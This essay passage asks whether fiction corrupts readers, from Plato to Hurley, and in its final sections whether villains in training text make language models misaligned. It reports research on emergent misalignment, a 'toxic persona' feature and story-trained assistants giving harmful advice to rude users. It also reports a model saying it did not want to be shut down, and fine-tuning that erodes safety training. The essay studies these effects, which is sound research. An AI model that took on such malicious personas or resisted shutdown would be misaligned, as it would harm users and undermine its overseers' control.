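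The behaviour also differs. Many assaults are impulsive, so a man who is in a cinema when he might have got into a fight may not get into one later. Couples can spend years reconsidering how many children to have, partly based on what seems normal. Seeing small, happy families every evening could change their sense of what is normal without creating a sudden urge. Joining the Klan probably also depended on what people thought their neighbours would accept. This explanation is plausible but largely untested, because records of births and Klan chapters do not show what people believed.

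The rise in lynchings is harder to reconcile with the fall in assaults, because both happened soon after people saw a film. But a lynching usually takes a group, and Ang suggests that the screenings may have helped racists find each other or feel that others shared their views. *The Birth of a Nation* also named a group to hate and presented violence against it as justice, which few modern action films do.

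Rare crimes would also be undetectable in Dahl and DellaVigna's data. The data contain an average of 1,454 assaults per weekend day, so three extra attacks over a month would make no noticeable difference. A film could therefore inspire a copycat murder and keep hundreds of other people out of fights on the same weekend.

None of these studies isolates the influence of a villain. The Klansmen in *The Birth of a Nation* are its heroes, and the soap operas made small families look attractive. Audiences seem to have adopted conduct that the stories presented as admirable or normal, which is different from copying a character the story condemns.

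## Does fiction pass on dispositions or only acts?

Someone who joined the Klan after seeing *The Birth of a Nation* did something new, but may have been just as racist beforehand. An older worry is that fiction changes people's character, so that those who spend enough time with cruel heroes become cruel themselves.

### Plato and Aristotle

The classic argument that fiction passes on dispositions comes from Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC in which Socrates describes an ideal city. Book III covers the education of the guardians, the city's soldiers and future rulers. Greek boys learned poetry by reciting it, which meant speaking as the characters. Socrates wants future guardians to play only characters with virtues such as courage and self-control. He argues that imitation practised from youth onwards becomes habit and "a second nature", affecting body, voice and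 mind.

In Book X of the Republic, Plato has Socrates say that the "heaviest count" against poetry is that it harms even good people in the audience, with very few exceptions. When a hero on stage weeps and beats his breast, spectators enjoy feeling sorry for him, although they would be proud of staying calm in their own troubles. They see no harm in this, since the misfortune isn't theirs. But Plato argues that sorrow that has grown strong on other people's misfortunes is hard to hold back in our own. He thinks the same happens with jokes, lust and anger. In his example, a man who laughs in the theatre at jokes he would be ashamed to tell ends up playing the comic poet at home.

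Both arguments are about dispositions. The theatregoer in Book X becomes worse at controlling himself, though he doesn't copy the hero's speech. The change shows long after the play, when he suffers a bereavement of his own.

A textbook commentary on LibreTexts points out that Plato's target is imitative poetry that aims at pleasure, which leaves room for poetry that aims at moral improvement. In *Plato’s Republic Book X*, Plato also calls knowledge of what imitations really are the "only antidote" to them.

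Aristotle, Plato's pupil, gave a different account in the *Poetics*, where he wrote that tragedy arouses pity and fear and so brings about the catharsis of such emotions. Landy (2010), in *Corruption by Literature*, thinks this was very likely a reply to Plato, but complains that nobody has specified how the purifying works. In the *Politics*, Aristotle compares the effect of certain music to a medical treatment and promises to explain catharsis in his work on poetry, but the surviving text of the *Poetics* contains no such explanation.

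The nineteenth-century scholar Jacob Bernays took the medical comparison seriously and read catharsis as a purging in which spectators discharge their emotions and go home relieved. Lessing, the dramatist who wanted a different ending for *Werther*, thought that tragedy turns passions into virtuous dispositions by teaching people to feel pity and fear in the right measure. Some modern scholars read the word as "clarification", through which the audience learns what deserves pity or fear.

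If Bernays was right, Aristotle thought that weeping at the theatre makes people weep less later, the opposite of what Plato thought. If Lessing was right, Aristotle agreed with Plato that the theatre shapes character but took a more favourable view of its influence. Lessing's reading gives fiction a weaker defence, because a play that can train pity well can presumably also train it badly.

According to Jonas (2023), Aristotle held that people who didn't form good habits in youth can't be morally educated later, while Plato thought they could. So Plato had more reason than Aristotle to think that the harm he described could be undone.

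### Imitation that nobody decides on

Plato described the harm but had no experiments to explain it. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought psychology could now explain it. In *Imitation, Media Violence, and Freedom of Speech* (2004), she argued that people imitate automatically, and she revised the argument two years later in *Bypassing conscious control*.

In one of the experiments Hurley cites, volunteers had to point to their nose when they heard "nose" and to a lamp when they heard "lamp". They did this perfectly when the experimenter also pointed to the right thing, but made mistakes when the experimenter pointed to the wrong one, although they were trying to follow the spoken instruction. In another, 14-month-old babies watched an adult switch on a light panel by touching it with his forehead, and a week later they used their own foreheads to do it. Other experimenters asked adults to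 think about either professors or football hooligans before a general-knowledge quiz. Those who thought about professors scored higher than people who had done neither exercise, and those who thought about hooligans scored lower. None of them saw a connection between the exercise and the quiz.

Hurley concludes that seeing or imagining an act makes people readier to perform it unless something holds them back. If this is true of violence, a film could influence viewers who sincerely disapprove of what they are watching, and they couldn't tell by introspection whether it had.

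This matters for free speech. Liberal states usually leave people alone unless they harm others, but they tolerate more harm from speech than from other conduct. Defenders of this exception say that free speech helps people find the truth, that democracy needs it, and that it respects autonomy, a person's ability to weigh reasons and decide. Hurley argues that violent entertainment does little for truth or democracy. If it also changes behaviour without viewers weighing any reasons, it doesn't serve their autonomy either, so it deserves little special protection. She suggests that makers might regulate themselves or face lawsuits, but she doesn't propose censorship, and she accepts that great art could be worth the harm.

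Hurley argues that both the attacker and the film-maker can be to blame, in reply to the objection that only the attacker is. People make many choices under influences they don't notice, and we still hold them responsible, but the attacker's responsibility doesn't reduce the film-maker's.

News is a harder case for Hurley, since people might imitate the violence in it too. She would protect it anyway, because voters need it and its main purpose is to report the truth. But the evidence that suicides are imitated is much stronger for news of celebrity deaths than for fiction, so she would give the strongest protection to the speech with the best evidence of harm. Hurley accepts this, and mentions imitated suicides as a harm that protected news may cause.

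Some films also combine violence with ideas. Hurley suggests asking whether the ideas in *The Matrix* would survive without the violence, as they would if the characters wore tweed instead of black leather. The test works less well for *Macbeth*, which makes no sense without the murder.

In the main published reply, *Media Violence and Freedom of Speech*, de Bruin (2008) argues that Hurley fails to set aside the argument from autonomy and that the data are no use to lawmakers. De Bruin's reasons for the second claim are that watching violence is too weakly linked to criminal violence that people copy without deciding to, and that nobody can identify the affected viewers in advance. The inability to identify viewers isn't decisive, because states ban drink-driving without knowing which drunk drivers will crash.

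The complaint about weak evidence has become more persuasive since 2008. Hurley relied on a consensus from around 2000, and illustrated the stakes with a hypothetical programme that made a tenth of its ten million viewers more aggressive. Later studies of violent games suggest a much smaller effect, mostly on minor aggression, and possibly none. When O'Donnell and colleagues organised a repeat of the quiz experiment in many laboratories in 2018, thinking about professors or hooligans made almost no difference to the scores. The pointing errors and the babies' imitation are more believable, but they involve simple movements that nobody had much reason to resist.

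### How to recognise a disposition

A novel about a torturer could affect a reader in several ways. He might learn a method that he would use only if he already wanted to hurt someone. He might act differently for a short time, such as by being rougher than usual in an argument that evening. He might come to believe that most people in the torturer's position would do the same, and so think less badly of those who do. Or he might begin to enjoy other people's pain, which is a disposition and the only one of these effects that would be a change of character.

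A disposition should last well beyond the reading and need no reminder of the story. It should also appear in situations unlike those in the story, so a reader who admires a fictional torturer should also be crueller to his dog and his employees. Beliefs about what is normal are the hardest to tell apart from dispositions, because they can also last for years. One way to tell them apart is to correct the belief. Someone who merely thought that torture was widely accepted is likely to change his behaviour on learning that it isn't, but someone who enjoys torture is not.

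In an experiment Hurley describes, children who had watched a violent scene featuring a walkie-talkie were more likely to behave aggressively afterwards when a walkie-talkie was present. The scene still influenced them after it ended, but the effect depended on a reminder. If the scene had changed their character, they would have been more aggressive without the walkie-talkie too.

The table holds the main findings on suicide, violence and social change against these three signs.

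| Story and outcome | How long the effect lasted | Did it reach unlike situations? | Did it need reminders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Casualty*, self-harm | Two weeks | Little sign of it; clearest for the method shown | Unknown |
| German student drama, suicides | Up to 70 days from the first episode | Unknown; figures cover only the method shown | Unknown; new episodes ran for six weeks |
| *13 Reasons Why*, girls' self-harm | Two months | No evidence beyond self-harm | Unknown |
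| Violent games, physical aggression | Up to four years, if real | Yes | Unknown; many children probably kept playing |
| *The Birth of a Nation*, Klan chapters | Years | Little sign of it; the Klan shared the film's cause | Robes and burning crosses supplied them |
| Brazilian soap operas, births | Years | Little sign of it; families became more like those on screen | New episodes supplied them |

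The suicide research does not show a change in disposition, since the increases in suicide were brief. But the researchers were looking for sudden rises. They would not notice if a novel left one reader in a hundred slightly more prone to despair for life, because the monthly totals would not spike.

The two long-lasting social changes look more like changed beliefs about what is normal or admirable. Only the surveys of violent games suggest something broader, because children who play shooting games and then push a classmate are not copying what they did in the game. That evidence is also the most disputed, partly because the effect didn't grow with longer follow-ups.

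Hurley's best evidence for a lasting change comes from research that followed American boys from the age of 8. Those who preferred violent television at 8 tended to be more aggressive at 18, and those with the strongest preference were the most likely to have been convicted of a serious crime by 30. But aggression at 8 did not strongly predict a preference for violent programmes at 18. The researchers took this difference as a sign that television affected aggression and not the reverse.

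But a third factor could produce the same pattern. Suppose that a hot temper, fixed since early childhood, has a correlation of 0.5 with violent viewing at 8, with aggression at 8 and with aggression at 18. By 18 everyone watches much the same programmes, so temper no longer affects viewing. Television has no effect at all in this example, yet the two correlations would be

$$r(\text{viewing at 8, aggression at 18}) = 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

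$$r(\text{aggression at 8, viewing at 18}) = 0.5 \times 0 = 0$$

Aggression at 8 is an imperfect measure of temper, so adjusting for it would lower the first figure only to 0.20. The researchers also adjusted for the boys' IQ and their parents' status and aggressiveness, which would remove some of the remaining problem but probably not all of it. The study is therefore a reason to take lasting effects seriously but can't establish them.

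### Portraying cruelty and endorsing it

Defenders of dark fiction usually say that a story should be judged by how it treats its cruel characters, not by whether it has any. Shakespeare portrays murder in *Macbeth* without recommending it. The philosopher Richard Moran imagined a version with the same events, in which Duncan's murder is unfortunate only because it interferes with Macbeth's sleep. People who easily accept the play's witches find it hard to accept that judgment of the murder.

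Philosophers call this reluctance to accept a story's wrong moral claims imaginative resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* traces the idea to David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). Hume accepted ancient poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring, but he objected when a poet described vicious conduct without any sign of disapproval: "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments."

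The standard modern example is a sentence by Kendall Walton in which a narrator says that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby because it was a girl. An author can make it true in a story that mice talk, but readers treat this sentence as only the narrator's opinion. Tamar Szabó Gendler (2000) pointed out that readers carry information both into and out of fiction. When they read a novel about a San Francisco hospital, they import facts such as the city's weather and export others such as the symptoms of a thyroid disease. Gendler argued that readers refuse to imagine Giselda's act as right because they feel the author is asking them to export that view to the real world.

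If Gendler is right, readers have a defence against corruption that Plato overlooked. How strong it is depends on why they resist. Walton thinks readers can't imagine such things at all, because whether an act is wrong depends on facts about the act, and an author can't change whether it is wrong without changing those facts. Kathleen Stock (2005) replied that the sentence about Giselda only lacks context. If every girl in Giselda's town faced a life of slavery, readers might begin to see her point. Critics object that this changes the example, since the original narrator gives no reason except that the baby was a girl.

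The objection is philosophically fair. But someone who wanted to make readers accept cruelty would do what Stock describes and invent facts that seem to justify it. *The Birth of a Nation* did this by inventing a threat to white families, though many viewers already held much the same view and needed little persuading.

Gregory Currie's 2002 explanation of imaginative resistance suggests that people who already want what a story celebrates will resist it least. Currie thinks readers can easily imagine believing something they don't believe, but find it harder to imagine wanting something unless a real desire supports it. Most people therefore resist a story in which killing a baby girl is good. But someone who already dreams of revenge would feel little resistance to a story that celebrates it.

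Stories can also make cruelty attractive without claiming it is right. A novelist can make the murderer the only witty character and never let him suffer for what he does, without writing a sentence like the one about Giselda for readers to reject. The children in Bandura's experiment imitated the attack on the doll when it had no consequences, though nobody had told them it was good. If Hurley is right about automatic imitation, disapproving of an act doesn't fully protect a viewer from its influence.

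Fiction that portrays wrongdoing without endorsing it also has critics. One argument against graphically violent horror films is that we have a duty to maintain our moral reactions, such as sympathy for victims, and that enjoying such films could damage them. Stoner defends the films in *Barbarous Spectacle and General Massacre* and thinks this argument is probably unsound. The argument depends on the factual claim that reactions to staged suffering carry over to real suffering. Plato made the same assumption about pity, but he feared people would feel too much of it.

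### If good novels improve readers, can bad ones corrupt them?

Many people who dismiss the idea that novels corrupt readers also believe that novels make readers kinder. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, because if stories can improve character, they can presumably also worsen it.

In *Literary Fiction and the Cultivation of Virtue*, Young (2019) argues that literary fiction makes readers more virtuous because they practise seeing things from other people's point of view, reflect on their own lives, and imitate good characters. He concedes that readers could also imitate bad characters, at least when the author treats them sympathetically. He found almost no psychologists who had tested this.

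The evidence that fiction improves people, like the evidence that it corrupts them, doesn't show a lasting change in disposition. Young describes an experiment by Johnson in which people read a story written to arouse compassion, after which the experimenter pretended to drop six pens by accident. Those who had felt the most empathy were almost twice as likely to help pick them up. But they helped soon after reading a story about kindness, and nobody has shown that they were more helpful a month later. People who were already kind may also have felt more for the characters and been more likely to help.

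*Art and civic values* (Currie 2024) summarises a meta-analysis of 130 studies with over 30,000 participants. Currie and his co-authors found that short reading assignments produced small benefits in the mental abilities tested, such as understanding other people's thoughts. He acknowledges that these benefits may be "just transient priming responses". Very few of the studies had looked for harm, so the team could not draw a conclusion about it.

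Experiments by Currie and several colleagues give little reason to expect large moral effects from fiction. Currie's *Papers on learning from fiction* lists two, with about 260 readers each, in which telling a story in the first or the third person made no difference to readers' social or moral thinking. Identification with the main character didn't seem to have any effect either. In another set of experiments, people read about an animal's plight. In the last of these, with 290 participants, those who read a fictional version expressed more concern for animals than those who read a true one, but were no more willing to donate money.

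Some admirers of literature try to avoid the symmetry by saying that a novel that harms character lacks real understanding of people and so isn't literature. Young has some sympathy for this definition but doesn't rely on it. He is right not to, because it makes "literature doesn't corrupt" true whatever happens to readers.

Imaginative resistance is a better answer, because readers might accept a story's good lessons and reject its bad ones. But readers can only judge those lessons by the values they already have, so the resistance that protects a decent reader from a cruel novel would also stop a humane novel from improving a prejudiced reader. An author who wants to improve the prejudiced reader has to overcome that resistance, and another author could use the same technique to corrupt a decent one.

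Kaufman and Libby's experiment, which Young also describes, used such a technique. Heterosexual readers thought better of gay people after a story that revealed late that its hero was gay, but not after one that revealed it early. Readers of the late version already shared his point of view by the time they found out. A novelist could presumably build sympathy in the same way for a man before revealing what he does to his prisoners.

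The philosopher Candace Vogler denies the benefit. She argues that people become generous by giving things away, and that reading is time spent away from anyone they could be generous to. If so, reading about cruelty isn't practice in cruelty either, and reading has neither effect on most readers. Young replies that pilots improve in flight simulators without leaving the ground. But engineers build a simulator from measurements of a real aircraft, and mistakes in it have consequences. A novel comes from its author's imagination, and nothing happens to a reader who misjudges a character.

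Currie makes a similar point in *Cracks in the glass*, comparing the novelist to a ski instructor who teaches from an animated cartoon. The cartoon skier may look elegant, but that doesn't show that anyone should ski that way. Currie thinks that moving scenes often give only an illusion of insight, because readers mistake the strength of their feelings for the truth of what they read. He also doubts that more empathy would reliably make people better. People empathise more easily with those close to them, and vivid accounts of wrongs done to their own group can stir up hatred of outsiders.

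Currie's critics think he asks too much of fiction. Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, objects that science also advances through bold imagination, which often turns out to be wrong. Boyd is right about this, but scientists have ways of finding out which ideas are wrong. A review of Currie's 2020 book, *Imagining and Knowing*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that his account of imagination is biased from the start against learning from fiction.

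Someone can doubt that people learn from fiction without doubting that it influences them. Currie gives the example of Oliver Stone's film *JFK*, which he considers unreliable and manipulative, but which strongly affected what even well-educated viewers believed about the Kennedy assassination. If feelings can change beliefs whether or not a story is accurate, fiction could mislead people even if it teaches them little. That would weaken the hope that good novels do more good than bad novels do harm. But a false belief about an assassination isn't a change of character, so the example doesn't support Plato's argument.

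In *Imagining and Knowing*, Currie also complains of a double standard: people who say that fiction causes bad behaviour have to provide evidence, while whole books praise its improving powers without any (quoted in Kjeldgaard-Christiansen 2020). But critics of particular novels can be just as careless. Young, who is cautious about harm in general, writes that Ayn Rand's novels have "undoubtedly" damaged the characters of generations of American teenagers, but cites no study of her readers.

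## Do villains in training text make language models villainous?

A language model trains on far more fiction than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the worry that readers will imitate cruel characters applies to it too. In principle, the question is easier to settle for models than for people, because researchers can't raise the same child twice on different books but could train two models on texts that differ only in their villains. Most of the existing evidence comes from less direct experiments.

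### How a model learns to write a villain

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts it to make this total as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually comes next and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

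Suppose a swindler in a novel tells a widow her savings are safe, after the narrator has revealed that he spent them. To predict his next line well, a model has to represent what he knows and what he wants her to believe. Her reply depends on whether she trusts him, and the next paragraph depends on what the narrator thinks of them both. Pretraining doesn't favour any of the three, so a model that predicts the widow well but the swindler badly has a higher $L$ than one that predicts both well.

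A pretrained model continues documents, and developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant. They give it conversations between a user and an assistant, and adjust it so that the assistant's replies become more helpful and less harmful. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the model learns many personas in pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them. A persona is a character whose manner and values the model reproduces. The assistant that users meet and the swindler are both personas.

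If they are right, the important question is which persona produces the replies, not whether the training text contained villains. Bandura's Bobo doll experiment similarly separated learning from performance.

The account also predicts how further training could bring out a villain. Each new example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, and Bayes' rule gives the effect of an example $D$ on the odds:

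$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid D)}{P(\text{helpful} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{malicious})}{P(D \mid \text{helpful})}$$

In an invented example, the odds that the assistant is malicious start at 1 to 10,000. A malicious programmer puts a security hole in half of all programs, and a helpful one does so in 1 program in 50. Each insecure program therefore multiplies the odds by 25, and after three of them the assistant is more likely to be malicious than helpful. Real training on insecure programs doesn't carry out this calculation and needs many more examples, but it should also shift the model toward malice.

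If the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both programmers would have supplied it, so the last fraction would be 1 and the odds would not change. Marks and colleagues report roughly this result. When researchers add such a request to the training examples, the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned.

### A bad habit that spreads

Betley and colleagues discovered this kind of spread in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small set of 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including arguments for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

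Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on good advice did not give misaligned answers.

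In another experiment, the team trained reasoning models using a score that rewarded bad answers, without giving them examples of such answers. These models became misaligned too. A score carries much less information than thousands of written examples, so the models probably drew on something they had already learned. References to taking on a "bad boy" persona appeared in some models' written reasoning.

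To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and picked the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. Adding this pattern to the activity of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

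The feature responds to villains. The pretraining-style documents that activate it most usually contain toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the paper's examples are quotations from such characters. Four of the other nine features respond to fiction, including sarcastic characters in fan fiction.

This is good evidence that the model represents misaligned assistants and fictional villains in partly the same way, but it doesn't show that the model learned to do so from fictional villains. The same feature also responds to dysfunctional relationships and to prompts meant to persuade a model to abandon its safety training, so a model trained without any novels might learn much the same feature from abuse on web forums.

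The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, only one ambiguous answer still counted as misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although the original fault had been in code. A change in which persona the model reproduces explains this better than a new malicious character built from nothing, because it would be surprising if so little unrelated training could remove a new character.

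### Is it really a villain?

The misaligned models often sound like comic-book villains. Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona feature and described the resulting answers as comically evil, and *Open Character Training* (2025) calls such personas closer to a cartoon villain than to a realistic malicious agent. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* mentions a case from public use, in which xAI's chatbot Grok for a short time sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. The name belongs to an enemy in a 1992 video game. Real people who mean harm seldom announce it, so this theatrical style suggests the models draw partly on fiction, or on people online who imitate it.

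But some evidence suggests that models fine-tuned on insecure code don't simply switch to a villain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave several models a questionnaire about moral values while they played eight toxic characters, such as a vengeful prison guard. The characters scored low on care and fairness, and tended to score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. None of the characters' answers matched those of the fine-tuned models. The paper concludes that the assistant persona had collapsed rather than been replaced by a villain.

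Eight characters are a small sample of the villains in a model's training text, and a mixture of several might match the insecure-code models' behavior better than any one. Still, if those models were imitating a standard villain, at least one of the eight should have been a close match.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment varies from question to question. They could predict the pattern from the model's internal activity on each question before the narrow fine-tuning, even in models that had only been through pretraining. So what a model learns in pretraining affects how it later goes wrong, but this doesn't show that villains in the training text are the cause.

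### Training directly on villains

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested whether villainous text causes misalignment by itself. They first made four open models misaligned by fine-tuning them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of a standard set of questions, compared with almost none after fine-tuning on good advice. The team then searched a million web documents for the text that most strongly activated each of 23 features that could produce misalignment.

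Many of the documents, including character descriptions from fan sites, were about dark fictional characters, domination and manipulation. Others were political blog posts, sarcastic reviews and first-person accounts of abuse. When the team fine-tuned a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents, that feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases.

The models' conduct hardly changed, though. For three of the features, the team tidied the human-written documents and added a matching request to each, so that the document became the assistant's reply. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The team then had another model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Fine-tuned on these instead, the model that had reached 4.6% gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones under 10% of the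 time. When the questions and answers were based on random documents, the same model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time.

The villainous content therefore had an effect only after a model had rewritten it as an assistant's answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role instead of teaching a new one. But their experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style. A fan page is also a strange reply to a user's question, which may be why the models trained on fan pages became incoherent before they could become misaligned.

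Training an assistant to answer as a villain is much more dangerous. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models on ordinary questions about health, careers and cars, with answers in the voice of an "evil" character. The models became strongly misaligned but kept their general knowledge. Fine-tuning on wrong advice produced almost no misalignment but made the models less accurate.

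The contrast with wrong advice is uncertain. Vetter and colleagues got 23% misaligned answers using harmful medical advice with Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Su and colleagues tested. The two studies used different advice and scoring, so Su and colleagues' near-zero result may depend on those choices. The finding about the evil character is easier to accept, but it comes from training a model to speak as a villain rather than training it on text about villains.

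Training a model to play one character can unintentionally weaken its safety. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) tested 95 models before and after fine-tuning for a particular role, and their average safety score fell from 98.5 to 74.8. The risk varied with the character's traits, which suggests that training on villains weakens safety more. But Qi and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that fine-tuning can undo safety training by accident, so part of the fall was probably due to fine-tuning itself rather than the character.

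### The helpful character who turns

The experiment closest to the original question varied how many stories showed a human character doing harm. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In most stories, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the rest, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper keeps a friendly tone but starts giving subtly harmful advice. These harmful stories made up 0%, 1.7% or 33.3% of each set.

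The researchers then had another model play a user in 720 conversations on subjects that the stories had not covered. When the user turned rude, the model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice 0.9% of the time. The rate was 16% when the training set included 100 harmful stories, and higher with 2,000. The model trained on 100 harmful stories never gave harmful advice to a polite user. In one example, the assistant first gave safe advice about a circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing it after the user was rude.

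So stories about people can change how an assistant behaves, and a small share of them can be enough. But the characters were not typical villains, and a second experiment suggests this matters. It used stories about two types of character, each with a harmless quirk. When someone told them not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the two quirks, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. When the researchers instructed the assistant to be dismissive, the pattern reversed.

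The assistant picks up more from characters who resemble it, which *Story Imprinting* calls the affinity effect. It picked up less from characters who sabotaged people throughout their stories than from helpful ones. A kind adviser who turns on an ungrateful friend may therefore be a worse influence than a tyrant who is cruel from the start. Similarly, research on identification in humans found that viewers close to a character's age were the most likely to imitate him, though the causes may be quite different.

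The results don't fit the simple persona account well. No stock character talks about bees when told not to do something, so the training can't have selected an existing character. It seems to have attached a new habit to helpful characters in general, including the assistant. An assistant could therefore learn a harmful habit from stories without becoming a villain.

Unlike a library of novels, these stories were 500 to 1,000 words long with little plot, and the models trained on nothing else during fine-tuning. In one test on a model without post-training, the affinity effect became much weaker when the researchers mixed the stories with pretraining-style text. A hundred stories scattered through billions of pages would probably affect a model far less than a hundred in a set of 6,000.

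Some evidence suggests that stories about people also influence language models in ordinary pretraining. *Story Imprinting* describes a 2023 study in which Grosse and colleagues estimated which pretraining documents had contributed most to particular outputs. When an assistant said it did not want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in a desert. A filter that removed stories about villains would have kept this one, because the person was not a villain.

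Later training may also weaken what a model learns from documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. If good values from documents fade this easily, bad ones may too, although nobody has run the same test with villains.

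### Toxic text that made correction easier

The best evidence against removing villains from training text, even if they do some harm, comes from one of the few experiments on pretraining itself. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on a cleaned collection of web pages and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up as much as 25% of the text. They kept the amount of clean text the same.

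The table shows how toxic two models' writing was on two tests, scored from 0 to 100, before and after various corrections. One model was trained on clean text and the other on 10% 4chan text.

| Correction | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
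| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after every correction. One of the corrections, steering, pushes the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes.

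Li and colleagues think that the clean model has too few examples to form a distinct idea of toxicity. A model has to fit more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts partly overlap. If unit vectors $v_i$ stand for the directions of different concepts, the team measures the entanglement of concept $i$ as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

When entanglement is 0, developers can push against one concept without affecting any other. At 0.8, pushing one unit against toxicity also moves some other concept by 0.8 units, which might damage the model's grammar or its knowledge of medicine. In a toy model, adding examples of a rare concept sharply reduced entanglement. In the larger models, simple classifiers could also identify toxic text more accurately from the models' internal activity after the models had trained on 4chan.

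The advantage is smaller than it appears in the last row of the table, because strong steering reduced the 4chan model's general ability to predict text more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model reduced it about as much as strong steering of the clean one. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text and shrank at higher percentages.

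Abusive forum posts are also a poor substitute for villains because they contain insults but usually no story, whereas a novel may show a villain's plans, his charm and what happens to his victims. A model that writes fewer insults may still be dishonest or harmful. The study is a good reason not to assume that deleting bad text makes a model safer, but showing that villains help in the same way would take a separate experiment.

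Safety filters can also miss text that makes a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026).

### How well do models play villains?

If post-training keeps a model close to the assistant persona, the model should play heroes better than villains. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this on then-leading models in *Too Good to be Bad*. They gave each model a character's profile and a scene, and asked it to act the part. They used 800 characters, divided equally among moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon.

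Another model acted as judge and scored each performance with this formula:

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

$D$ is the total penalty for acting out of character, $D_m$ is the largest single penalty, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 and 2.71 for the two groups in between, and 2.62 for villains. Models often replaced a villain's scheming with open aggression, and safety-trained models with good general scores did particularly badly.

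The gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains equals little more than one extra penalty point, and a single inconsistency can carry a penalty of one to five points. So the models could play villains, but less well than paragons. The biggest drop came between flawed people and egoists, which suggests that an assistant trained to help already has difficulty playing selfish characters.

Yi and colleagues attribute models' poor portrayals of villains to safety training, which fits the persona account. But villains made up only 2.6% of the nearly 55,000 portrayals in the collection they drew their test from. If villains are as rare in pretraining text, models may play them badly partly because they trained on relatively few examples. Comparing the same models before and after post-training would help separate the two explanations.

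### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied only the share of villainous human characters in pretraining text. Vetter and colleagues write that they lacked the computing budget to add or remove their documents during pretraining.

Such an experiment could start with a large collection of stories, each in two versions of the same length. In one version a villain causes the misfortune, and in the other an accident or an honest mistake does. Researchers would train otherwise identical models on mixes in which, say, 0%, 3% or 10% of the characters are villains, then give them all the same post-training. They would test the models before and after post-training, since it may remove an effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed the training text about AI and found that post-training removed most of the effect on dark personality traits.

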